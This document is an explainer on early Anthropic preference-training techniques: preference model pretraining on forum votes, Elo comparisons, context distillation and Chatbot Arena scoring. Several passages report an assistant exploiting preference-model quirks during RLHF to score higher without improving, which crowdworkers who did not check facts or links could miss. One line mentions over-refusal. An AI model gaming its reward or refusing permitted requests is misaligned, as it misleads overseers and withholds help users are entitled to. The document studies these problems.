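# Preference model pretraining and other early Anthropic assistant techniques that industry did not adopt

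## How preference training works and what Anthropic proposed in 2021 and 2022

Preference model pretraining (PMP) teaches a language model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, starting with votes from public internet forums. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues used it to build a working assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Together, the papers proposed half a dozen techniques, including a chess-style rating for comparing assistants. Other developers adopted some of these techniques, often under other names, but not others.

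### From language model to assistant

In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. It might follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example responses and the developer trains the model to imitate them. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in early 2022, became the standard reference for this kind of training. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts InstructGPT's supervised stage at roughly 10,000 examples. But a developer who relies on imitation must either train only on the very best responses, which are few, or teach the model to copy mediocre ones as well.

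Comparisons avoid this problem because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two responses each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from the chosen response, so a single chat yielded about four preference pairs. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A preference pair records only which response the worker chose over the other. Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong and the model can still learn from the choice.

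The developer then trains a preference model on these pairs. This is a language model with a small added output layer, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response one number, higher when people are likelier to prefer it. Many authors call it a reward model. Training works by comparing the numbers for the two responses in a pair. If r_good is the score of the response that the person chose and r_bad the score of the other, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

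loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

with natural logarithms. The formula comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, which gives each item a strength and sets the chance that item i beats item j at i's share of their combined strength. If the strength is exp(r), the chance that people prefer the good response works out as 1 / (1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)). The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance, so it is small when the model gave a high probability to what the person in fact chose.

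Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.8, a difference of 1.2. Then exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the loss is log(1.30), or about 0.26. The predicted probability that the person prefers the chosen response is 1/1.30, or about 77%. If the person had chosen the other response, the same scores would have given a loss of about 1.46, and training would have changed the two scores much more. Equal scores give a prediction of 50% and a loss of about 0.69.

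The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.8. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two separately trained preference models are not comparable. Askell and colleagues took this loss from earlier work on learning from human preferences, and Lambert shows that the form InstructGPT used is algebraically identical. Anthropic changed the data that the preference model was trained on first.

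### Using the preference model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 prompts from their human conversations and 369,000 written by a language model for this training.

The preference model is imperfect, and an assistant that trains against it for long enough will find responses that score well without being better. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained the assistant against the first model and checked its responses with the second. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's, a sign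 that the assistant was exploiting the first model's quirks.

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = preference score − λ × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the current model's probabilities for possible responses differ from the starting model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant λ, which Bai and colleagues set to 0.001, determines how heavily the formula penalizes drift from the starting model. D typically stayed under 100, so the penalty lowered a score by less than 0.1. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred rises only from 50% to about 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

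A preference model can also select responses without any further training of the assistant. *WorldPM* (2025), a later study of preference models trained on forum data, describes sampling N responses to the prompt, scoring them all, and outputting the one with the highest score. This method is usually called best-of-N or rejection sampling. Anthropic most often used an N of 16. Crowdworkers' ratings rose as N increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, and the researchers roughly estimated that their best RLHF models did about as well as best-of-64, or better. Best-of-N requires extra computation every time it is used. With an N of 64, the assistant must generate 64 responses to return one, and the user cannot watch the answer appear word by word because the choice comes only after all the candidates are complete.

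### The two papers and the shortage they faced

Both papers used the same seven language models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), each roughly four times the size of the one before. Their stated aim was an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. The obstacle was the supply of human judgements. Askell and colleagues expected these datasets to be small and expensive, typically with thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

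In the second paper, Bai and colleagues gathered 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from their first model. They collected another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons from best-of-N models, and 22,000 on helpfulness alone from RLHF models, for a total of about 162,000. When the team first reviewed its workforce, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The judgements were also noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. Human comparisons are still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks.

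Public forums, meanwhile, held millions of votes that people had cast for nothing. PMP was an attempt to use them, and several of the other proposals also economise on human effort in one way or another:

- Preference model pretraining: train the preference model on millions of public pairs, drawn from Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism, before it sees any purpose-made comparisons.
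- Elo scoring: let people chat with two assistants at once, record which response they pick, and turn the win rates into one rating per assistant.
- Context distillation: train a model to behave without a long prompt as it behaves with one.
- Flagging unusual requests: measure how far a request lies from ordinary ones in the model's internal representation, and turn away those that lie far off.
- RLHF without a supervised stage: go to reinforcement learning without first training on human-written example responses.
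- Weekly retraining: collect comparisons on the newest assistant, retrain the preference model and the assistant on the enlarged data, and repeat. Anthropic did this about once a week for some five weeks.

Anthropic used most of these techniques together in one training process. At the start of the second project, the only assistant available was a context-distilled model, trained to behave as if it had been prompted with 14 invented conversations. Crowdworkers compared its responses, and those comparisons were used to train a preference model that had already been through PMP, as had every preference model in the second paper. That preference model picked the best of 16 responses for the next batch of comparisons, and the RLHF models came after. Context distillation partly replaced the missing supervised stage. Bai and colleagues described it as closer to prompting than to fine-tuning, but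 it gave RLHF a starting model that already behaved like an assistant.

Anthropic also wrote that it thought only collecting human feedback, preference modelling and RLHF were essential. This list leaves out context distillation, and the wording doesn't make clear whether preference modelling includes PMP. Either way, a reader in 2022 looking for the simplest way to build an assistant could conclude from Anthropic's statement that much of the rest was optional.

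### Four explanations and what each predicts

Weak results, changes of scale, cheaper substitutes and loss of access to the data could each explain why developers did not adopt a technique. More than one of these reasons may apply, and they may differ between techniques. Published recipes are also incomplete evidence because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Developers whose published recipe omits PMP may have used it without reporting it.

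If the results were weak, controlled experiments should show it. Training the same language model on the same purpose-made comparisons, with and without PMP, should give nearly the same results, even where comparisons are few. Teams that tried the technique independently should also report no gain. The early evidence may well have been thin, but that is a separate claim. *WorldPM* faults the 2021 experiments for resting on just 5,000 human preference samples. This is a little harsh, as one of the data sets, on summarisation, had 64,000 training pairs, but the comparisons across model sizes do stop at 5,000.

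According to the scale explanation, PMP worked but developers outgrew it. PMP trains a preference model before it sees purpose-made comparisons, so the benefit should shrink as the number of those comparisons grows, and teams with few of them should still find PMP useful. Askell and colleagues saw a smaller gain at 5,000 pairs than at 500, and Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, used about a million. However, larger models gained more from PMP than small ones in the 2021 experiments, so the scale explanation has to rest on growth in data rather than model size.

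Scale could also have made context distillation less useful, at least for saving space. Anthropic's prompt took up all but about 1,500 tokens of an 8,192-token context window. Training the prompt's effect into the model frees that space, but this matters less when the window is much larger.

Another possible explanation is that industry chose cheaper substitutes. One is the AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses. Lambert traces the research on such judges to the cost of human preference data. Many new teams now skip human comparisons and use AI labels or a ready-made preference model. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, a verifiable reward (an automatic check against a known answer or a unit test) can replace the preference model entirely. If substitutes are the reason, they should match or beat the older technique at equal or lower cost in direct trials,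 and they should appear in recipes where the older technique would have gone. Techniques with no cheap replacement should have survived. This explanation is hard to separate from scale, since AI labels are one of the reasons preference data became plentiful. The cleanest test compares forum votes with AI labels directly, using the same number of pairs for each.

Loss of access is the narrowest explanation because it covers only techniques that need forum votes. That includes PMP but not Elo scoring or the flagging of unusual requests. Context distillation used Stack Exchange questions, but other questions would have worked. The main test of this explanation is timing. Anthropic used free public copies of Stack Exchange and Reddit. If loss of access was the reason, developers should have used PMP while such copies were easy to get and stopped when the sites restricted them, and companies that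 later paid for a licence should have been able to continue. If developers had already passed over PMP while the data was free, the restrictions did not cause that decision.

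## Anthropic's controlled experiments on pretraining with forum votes

To measure what PMP adds, Askell and colleagues used it for some models and skipped it for others. They then trained both groups on the same purpose-made comparisons and tested them on comparisons not used in training. For most tasks, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better text gets the higher score, so random guessing gives 50%.

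Before Anthropic's experiments, several groups had found that fine-tuning a language model on many simple tasks makes it generally better at following instructions. The closest earlier work was Delphi, a model for judging ethical questions, which applied what it learned from one ethics dataset to another. Anthropic wanted to know whether preferences learned from one dataset carry over to another that has little in common with it, for example from Stack Exchange answers to article summaries.

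### The public pairs

Anthropic made pairs from its three public sources as follows:

| Source | Better text | Worse text | Training pairs | Test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | The answer with the higher score | Another answer to the same question | 5.8 million | 59,000 |
| Wikipedia | A page section after an editor undid suspected vandalism | The same section before the repair | 1.4 million | 14,000 |
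| Reddit | A comment thread that ends in the comment with more upvotes | The same thread with a less popular last comment | 1.1 million | 11,000 |

The researchers trained on each source separately and on all three together. The mixture has 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. To decide which of two answers was better, Askell and colleagues gave each a score:

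score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total got −1. For example, if a question has two answers, the asker might have accepted one with 30 upvotes, while the other has 6. The accepted answer gets 5 because log₂(31) is about 4.95, and acceptance raises that to 6. The other gets 3 because log₂(7) is about 2.81. The accepted answer is therefore the better one in this pair.

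Because the score is logarithmic, doubling an answer's upvotes adds about one point, so acceptance by the asker counts about as much as doubling the votes. Scores are rounded, so any answer with between 22 and 44 upvotes gets a 5. Answers with 25 and 40 upvotes therefore tie and can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. Anthropic used only questions where at least two answers had different scores. The scores only determine which answer in a pair ranks higher and aren't given to the model, so a pair with scores of 6 and 3 is treated the same in training as a pair with scores of 6 and 5. The formula also ignores when answers were posted. Earlier answers have longer to collect votes, so some pairs probably favor an answer because it was posted sooner.

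The Reddit rule was cruder, since the comment with more upvotes counted as the better one, apparently by any margin. Anthropic tried to compensate by taking comments only from about 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that it thought had the best data, including AskHistorians, explainlikeimfive and personalfinance. It also removed deleted comments and comments by bots. It left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because that forum overlaps with one of the ethics tests that came later. Otherwise, a gain on that test might only have meant that the model had already seen the material.

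The Wikipedia pairs come from reverted vandalism rather than votes. Vandalism here includes false, misleading and irrelevant text. Editors who undo it often say so in the comment attached to the edit, so Anthropic searched the edit history for those comments. It kept only the sections that the edit had changed and removed links, citations and tables. About a sixth of the data in the mixture therefore reflects one editor's judgement, usually an easy one, rather than a crowd's.

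### Binarisation

A preference model can train on ranked pairs directly, with the loss described earlier. Askell and colleagues found that it worked better to take each pair apart first. From a ranked pair in which answer A beats answer B, binarisation makes two new pairs:

- the label GOOD followed by A beats the label BAD followed by A;
- the label BAD followed by B beats the label GOOD followed by B.

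In the example, A is the accepted answer, with 30 upvotes. The model should score it higher when it is labeled GOOD than when it is labeled BAD, and do the reverse for the answer with 6 upvotes. Both texts in a new pair contain the same answer, so the model only has to judge whether each label fits that answer, without placing the two answers on a common scale.

This loses some information. The answer with 6 upvotes counts as bad here because the other answer scored 6, but it would have counted as good next to an answer with no upvotes, which scores 0. Across the data, middling answers therefore count as good in some pairs and bad in others, and only answers near the top or bottom are classified consistently.

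Binarisation doubles the number of pairs, so the mixture grows to about 16.6 million pairs, or 33 million texts. Anthropic limited each text to 1,024 tokens and went through the data once, so the whole stage used at most 34 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion in the language models' ordinary pretraining. PMP therefore required little extra compute for a developer already able to train such a model. A developer also needs to run it only once per model, since the resulting network can be the starting point for any number of preference tasks.

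### Why the preference loss was not enough

All the main experiments also used an end-of-context token, a special marker that closes every text and on which the model produces its score. Without it, the model would have to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might end, even though the next few words could reverse the meaning. Askell and colleagues found that the marker improved accuracy both with and without PMP, so it is useful for preference models in general and doesn't explain PMP's advantage.

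The other detail was essential. During PMP, Anthropic trained the model to do two things at once, to score the pair correctly and to predict the better text word by word, as in ordinary language-model pretraining:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modelling loss on the better text

Both weights were 1. In a binarised pair, the better text is the one with the correct label. Taken literally, this means the model is also trained to predict the worse answers, labelled BAD.

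To see what each part of PMP contributed, the researchers ran it on the Reddit pairs in three ways and compared the results with no PMP. They then fine-tuned every model in the same way, using both losses.

| Training before fine-tuning | Result after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| No PMP | The baseline |
| Language-modelling loss only | About the same as the baseline |
| Preference loss only | Better than the baseline with few comparisons, worse with more |
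| Both losses | Better than the baseline and than either loss alone |

Askell and colleagues show this in graphs for summarisation and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and they report the same pattern for their other data.

Training on Reddit comments with language modelling alone did not improve the model, so extra text alone does not explain the gains from PMP. Ordinary pretraining had also already included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, so the new information in PMP was the judgements about which text was better.

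It is harder to explain why the preference loss failed on its own. Anthropic hypothesized that a model trained only to pick winners learns shortcuts, such as relying on a text's length or how often certain words appear, that work on Reddit but fail elsewhere. Training the model to predict the text as well would force it to keep track of what the text means. The researchers did not look inside the models to check this.

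The obvious way to reproduce PMP is to run a standard preference-model training script, which uses only the preference loss, on a large file of forum pairs and then fine-tune. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a team doing this with a decent supply of comparisons would have ended up with a worse preference model than if it had skipped PMP, and could reasonably have concluded that forum votes don't help. The paper's main text mentions the extra loss in one bullet point, and the experiment showing how much it matters is in an appendix.

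### How much PMP helped

The fine-tuning tasks came from three sources:

- **Summarisation.** People had compared two summaries of the same text, and Anthropic set aside 29,000 of these comparisons for testing.
- **HellaSwag.** The model reads the description of an event and picks the most sensible continuation. Anthropic paired the right ending with a randomly chosen wrong one.
- **Ethics.** This is a collection of five tasks. In four of them (commonsense morality, justice, deontology and virtue) each item has a right answer, for example that an action is or isn't acceptable. The fifth, utilitarianism, asks which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

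Scoring was stricter for justice, deontology and virtue, where a model earned credit only if it got every item in a group right.

Askell and colleagues averaged accuracy over all seven tasks. With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, PMP on the mixture clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, which were the three largest of the seven (2.7, 13 and 52 billion), and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 comparisons the large models still gained, though less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the researchers plotted a learning curve for each task, and most of the benefit came below about 10,000 comparisons. They also wrote that PMP often raised a model's final accuracy, which would mean that it does more than reduce the data needed.

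Each of the three sources of pairs helped on its own. The Wikipedia result is a little surprising, since spotting vandalism seems unrelated to judging summaries. The 52-billion-parameter model again benefited more than the smaller models when fine-tuned on the seven tasks, even though it did less well on the public pairs themselves than the trend from smaller models predicted. There may have been too few pairs for a model that large, or the training settings may not have suited it.

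Askell and colleagues show the gain from PMP only in graphs and give no average in the text. The figures they do state, 5 points and 2 points, compare PMP on binarised pairs with PMP on ranked pairs, so they don't measure the benefit of PMP itself. A later paper, *CodePMP* (2024), showed that a gain of about 7 points in accuracy is possible. It used PMP on pairs of code samples, without forum votes, and measured the gain after fine-tuning on 8,500 coding comparisons.

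The billion-parameter threshold probably didn't deter other developers. According to Bai and colleagues, the largest preference model that OpenAI trained for InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters, well within the range where PMP had helped. But the threshold could have misled academic groups, because a university lab that tried PMP on a model with a few hundred million parameters, a common size in 2022, should have expected to find no benefit.

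### Why judgements transferred better than rankings

Averaged over the tasks, binarised pairs beat ranked pairs by 5 percentage points with 500 comparisons and by 2 points with 5,000, though individual results varied a lot. If the advantage kept falling by 3 points for every tenfold increase in data, it would disappear at about 23,000 comparisons, but two measurements are weak evidence of a trend.

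Preference model pretraining (PMP) worked better with binary judgements than with rankings, which Askell and colleagues say surprised some of them. A preference model is supposed to learn a ranking, so practising on rankings ought to help. Elsewhere in the same paper, they had also found that learning from comparisons beat imitation by a wide margin when the task involved degrees of quality, but barely at all when answers were simply right or wrong.

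Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked forum pairs learns a detailed order that may be wrong for the next task. Reddit users may like jokes more than careful explanations, for instance, and a preference model for an assistant would have to unlearn this. Training on good-or-bad judgements teaches a less detailed order, so the model has less to unlearn.

To test this, the researchers built artificial data in which they controlled how much two rankings disagreed. They put the 676 two-letter combinations from AA to ZZ in a random order. Each text was one combination repeated several times, and the better text in a pair was the one whose combination came earlier in the order. This order, the control ranking, stood for the final task. They then made four scrambled versions by swapping randomly chosen combinations 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. Ten swaps can displace at most 20 combinations,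 or 3% of the list, while 640 swaps leave about 15% untouched. A fifth data set only labelled the top half of the control ranking good and the bottom half bad.

Five models each trained on one of these five data sets before fine-tuning on the control ranking, and a sixth skipped this first stage. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more comparisons the model needed to learn the control ranking. Past a certain amount of scrambling, the model that had skipped the first stage learned faster. The good-or-bad labels helped about as much as a moderately scrambled ranking.

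The experiment shows convincingly that a mismatched ranking can be worse than none, but it is weaker evidence for binarisation. Askell and colleagues took their good-or-bad labels from the control ranking, so the labels were coarse but always correct for the final task. With real forum data, the labels come from users' votes, so if users rank answers in an order that is wrong for an assistant, the labels will also be wrong to some degree. A closer test would have binarised the most scrambled list and checked whether that removed the harm.

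The researchers concluded that the best data for PMP would closely resemble the final comparisons, but that such data usually doesn't exist in quantity, and that binarised forum votes are a compromise that is less likely to go badly wrong. This suggests a weakness in the technique that more forum pairs would not fix. The case for forum votes is much weaker once somebody can produce millions of comparisons that do resemble the final task.

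### Pairs that hardly needed votes

Anthropic tried one alternative source of pairs. It trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better texts in the Reddit data. In each pair, it then kept the better human comment and replaced the worse one with a comment written by this model. Distinguishing the two comments therefore partly means distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

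PMP on these pairs beat PMP on ordinary Reddit pairs by a clear margin on HellaSwag and by a smaller one on summarisation, but results on the ethics tasks were mixed. Askell and colleagues suspected that the gains came from machine-written text in the tests, which gives an advantage to a model that has learned to recognise machine writing. Every wrong ending in HellaSwag is machine-written, as were many of the summaries, while the ethics tasks contain no machine-written text.

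A chat assistant's preference model usually has to choose between two responses that both came from a model, so being able to detect machine writing wouldn't help it much. This skill was also of little use by itself in another experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained a model to mark each word of a text as human or machine-written, then used it to choose among 100 candidate answers on a test of word prediction. It did much worse than the original language model, which ranked the answers by the probabilities it assigned them. The researchers cautioned that this was not a sound way to use such a detector.

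In this version, votes were used only to pick out good human text, and the researchers pointed out that any other good human text could replace it. A developer that wanted to do PMP but couldn't get forum votes therefore had an alternative from the beginning, which Anthropic thought deserved further work.

Anthropic also tried averaging the scores of two summarisation preference models, one with PMP on Reddit and the other with PMP on Stack Exchange. Since each forum reflects different tastes, the models might make different mistakes, and averaging might cancel some of them. Accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point, most likely because the two models made mostly the same mistakes after fine-tuning on the same summaries.

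### From seven tests to an assistant

The 2021 results are indirect evidence about assistants. Five of the seven tasks are ethics questions, and four of those have fixed answers, so they don't involve preferences. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test. Only the summarisation data consists of people choosing between two responses to the same request, and it covers a single kind of request. None of the tasks is a conversation. An average over these seven tasks is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether PMP would help a model predict which chat response a crowdworker will pick.

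The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning. Askell and colleagues expected an assistant's performance to improve roughly in proportion to the quality of the preference model that trained it. That is plausible, but they didn't train one assistant against a preference model with PMP and another against one without it, and then ask people which assistant they preferred. A developer deciding in 2022 whether to build the extra stage would have wanted that comparison most. Accuracy on held-out pairs is only a proxy for how good the resulting assistant will be, because two preference models can be equally accurate on ordinary responses and still differ in how easily an assistant can exploit them.

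Anthropic's next paper had the conversations, crowdworkers and reinforcement learning needed to settle both matters, but Bai and colleagues had already adopted PMP as standard and put every preference model through it, which left no models without PMP for comparison. They used the mixture of all three sources and kept the first paper's settings, including the end-of-context token. The learning rate was a tenth of the ordinary pretraining rate during PMP and a hundredth of it during fine-tuning.

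The second paper had about 162,000 human comparisons, 32 times the 5,000 at which the first paper had found a reduced gain. Most of its experiments used the 140,000 comparisons that came from the context-distilled and best-of-N models. One of the smaller experiments, a test of how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, used 42,000. These amounts are all well beyond the range in which the first paper had measured the average gain from PMP, so it is unclear how much PMP helped the 2022 assistant, if it helped at all.

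The appendix on preference models doesn't settle this, because every model in its experiments had been through PMP. In it, Bai and colleagues report how accuracy changes with model size, the amount of data, the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the weight given to each. Testing models without PMP would have required little extra training by the standards of the project. The researchers went through the human data only once, so a single training run traces accuracy from the first comparison to the last. One more run per model size, starting from the plain language model, would have shown how much PMP helped at every point up to 140,000 comparisons.

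The appendix does, however, make it possible to say how large a gain would have been worth having. For helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, where P is the number of parameters in the preference model and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the comparisons raises accuracy by 0.015 × 0.69, or about one percentage point. Quadrupling the size of the model does about the same. So if PMP still added one point at 80,000 comparisons, Anthropic would have lost as much accuracy by leaving it out as by discarding half of its human data. Anthropic paid people to make each comparison, so even a gain too small to notice on a graph could have justified a stage that used free data. PMP would have been harder to justify if the gain had shrunk to a tenth of a point,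 because about 7% more comparisons would have given the same improvement without an extra stage to build and maintain.

The formula fits only helpfulness. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on the old summarisation data, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They wondered whether this was because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. PMP could also explain the change. In 2021 it had begun to help at about a billion parameters, which is within the same range, and summarisation was one of the tasks. But the graph includes no model trained without PMP, so it can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

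The reinforcement learning experiments have a similar gap. In the test that used one preference model to check another, Anthropic varied the size of the models and found that larger ones were harder to exploit, but it didn't vary PMP. Bai and colleagues warned that the two models might share weaknesses, which the check would not detect. PMP could produce such weaknesses because both models trained on the same millions of forum pairs before they saw their separate halves of the human data. If those pairs had taught both models to favour long answers, for example, an assistant could have raised both scores by writing more, and the scores would still have agreed.

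## Human comparison trials and Elo scores

Besides checking one preference model against another, Anthropic had people compare its assistants directly and turned their choices into Elo scores, a rating best known from chess. An Elo score summarises how often people choose an assistant's responses over those of other assistants, so it applies to the whole assistant rather than to a single text, as a forum vote or a preference score does.

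### The 2021 trial

Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better answer to each message. The researchers randomised the position of the two answers. They also slowed the faster model's text to match the slower model's, so that workers couldn't easily recognise a small model by its speed. They collected about 6,000 comparisons, roughly three to five per conversation.

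No model in this trial had been trained with RLHF. Five of them, ranging from about 200 million to 52 billion parameters, received Anthropic's long prompt. The researchers also tested the two largest with a short prompt containing one conversation, and tested a context-distilled version of each.

Each fourfold increase in model size added about the same number of Elo points up to 13 billion parameters, but the score hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the similar scores to the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

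The flattening only among the largest models fits better with workers who could spot a bad answer but could not tell which of two good answers was better than with carelessness alone. Random choices would have narrowed every gap in the trial, including those between small models. For example, a lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time. If workers chose at random in a quarter of cases, that win rate would fall to about 60% and the measured lead to about 74 points. The workers' requests may also have been too easy to separate the largest models.

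Workers in the trial preferred the fully prompted models to the context-distilled ones about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 21 Elo points. The researchers called this weak evidence that distillation had made the models slightly worse.

### Elo scores and preference scores

If E_A and E_B are the Elo scores of assistants A and B, then

chance that people prefer A's response = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

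The preference model's formula, with scores r_A and r_B, has the same shape but uses e in place of 10 and doesn't divide by 400. The two formulas give equal chances when the exponents match. Since 10^x is the same as e^(x × ln 10), this requires

E_A − E_B = (400 / ln 10) × (r_A − r_B)

A preference score higher by 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points (400/ln(10)) and a win rate of about 73% (1/(1 + e^(−1))).

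Bai and colleagues give the same factor, but their win-rate formula is easy to misread. Its exponent has no minus sign, so the formula works only if the difference is the opponent's score minus the assistant's. A reader who subtracts the other way, which is more natural, would conclude that an assistant with a 100-point lead wins only 36% of the time.

The last column of this table shows roughly how many independent comparisons are needed for the expected win rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

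| Elo lead | Win rate | Difference in preference score | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.06 | 4,800 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 0.14 | 780 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.29 | 200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.58 | 50 |
| 174 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 20 |

Anthropic calculated the scores by counting each choice as a win for one assistant and finding the scores that made the observed wins most likely. This is equivalent to minimising the preference model's loss, summed over all the choices, but with one score for each assistant instead of one for each response. If there are only two assistants, the difference between their scores is the one that predicts the observed win rate. Three or more assistants must all be ranked on a single scale, even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

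Elo scores from different trials aren't directly comparable. In 2022, the Elo gaps between context-distilled models of different sizes were smaller than those between prompted models in 2021. Bai and colleagues attributed this mainly to a change in how the models picked each word. They also suspected that the workers had changed or had come to expect more after weeks of chatting with better assistants.

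### Testing the preference model against people

Differences in preference model scores can be converted to differences in Elo scores, so crowdworkers can test a preference model's predictions by comparing responses. The assistant's average preference score rises during RLHF, and multiplying the rise by 174 gives the assistant's predicted Elo lead over its starting version. If crowdworkers prefer the new version less often than this lead implies, the preference model has overestimated the improvement.

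Bai and colleagues tested their final assistants by having crowdworkers compare versions saved at different points in training. The assistants had improved substantially, but their Elo scores were well below what the preference model predicted.

Much of the gap arose because the preference model had scored a different kind of conversation from the crowdworkers' chats. During training, the assistant added one response to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' chats, the two assistants under test wrote every response. When the researchers had the preference model score these chats, its predictions came much closer to the workers' choices but were still too high.

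Bai and colleagues also suspected that differences in preference scores can't be reliably added between versions that are far apart. If version B scores 2 points above version A, and version C scores 2 points above version B, the scores predict that people will prefer C to A 98% of the time. The 88% predicted for each step may be accurate while the 98% is too high. The remaining possibility, which the test was meant to detect, was that the assistant had learned to write responses that the preference model rated higher than people did.

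The crowdworkers were also an imperfect standard. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers in 63% of about 320 comparisons, and the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often on the same sample. Bai and colleagues thought the sample was unrepresentative, because the preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But ordinary noise in the workers' choices can't explain why Elo scores fell short of the predictions, because the preference model was trained on choices by the same kind of workers and its predictions should already have allowed for their errors.

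Crowdworkers also rarely checked facts, and they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. An Elo trial can therefore show that an assistant has exploited the preference model only when people notice the flaws in its responses. In another comparison, crowdworkers chose the final assistant's responses over those of professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of 49 Elo points. Bai and colleagues warned that this result might not reflect performance on real tasks.

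Bai and colleagues called this kind of test rigorous but slow and expensive, so they relied on a second preference model for most of their checks. Successive versions of an assistant tend to be similar, and as the table shows, detecting a 10-point difference takes almost 100 times as many comparisons as detecting a 100-point one. Each version also needs new human comparisons, while a second preference model can score any number of new responses without more human work.

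### Chatbot Arena

Elo scores became familiar through Chatbot Arena, a public website that launched in May 2023. Visitors type a request, receive responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. The research group LMSYS developed the site with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and reported more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models (LMSYS, 2024). The site later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena.

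At first, LMSYS used the method that chess organisations use, which updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how quickly ratings move. With a K of 32, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points, and beating one rated 400 points higher adds 29. Recent games count for more, which makes sense for chess players because their strength changes. Most language models don't change after release, but their ratings still depend on the order in which votes are counted. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the ratings varied so much that the team shuffled the votes 1,000 times to get stable scores.

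In December 2023, LMSYS replaced this method with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes at once, regardless of their order. The ratings and rankings hardly changed, but the estimates of uncertainty became more precise. Anthropic had calculated its "Elo scores" this way from the start, taking little more than the 400-point scale from chess. The change therefore brought the Arena closer to Anthropic's technique, even though the Arena stopped calling its method Elo. LMSYS had cited chess when explaining its original choice, and the method may well have spread without any influence from Anthropic's papers.

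Anthropic discarded comparisons when the worker was unsure, while LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. If A wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its lead is 89 Elo points under Anthropic's rule and 70 under LMSYS's.

The new method also assumes a model doesn't change, so LMSYS began to rate different versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS couldn't say whether users really preferred the older version, because the site's visitors might have changed and the March version had not been compared with the newer models.

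### Votes for style

In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of the Arena, higher than many people thought its abilities justified. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared its responses with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and pointed to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks and Claude's tendency to refuse slightly too many requests.

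LMSYS responded with style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, with r for a model's strength,

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + β × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

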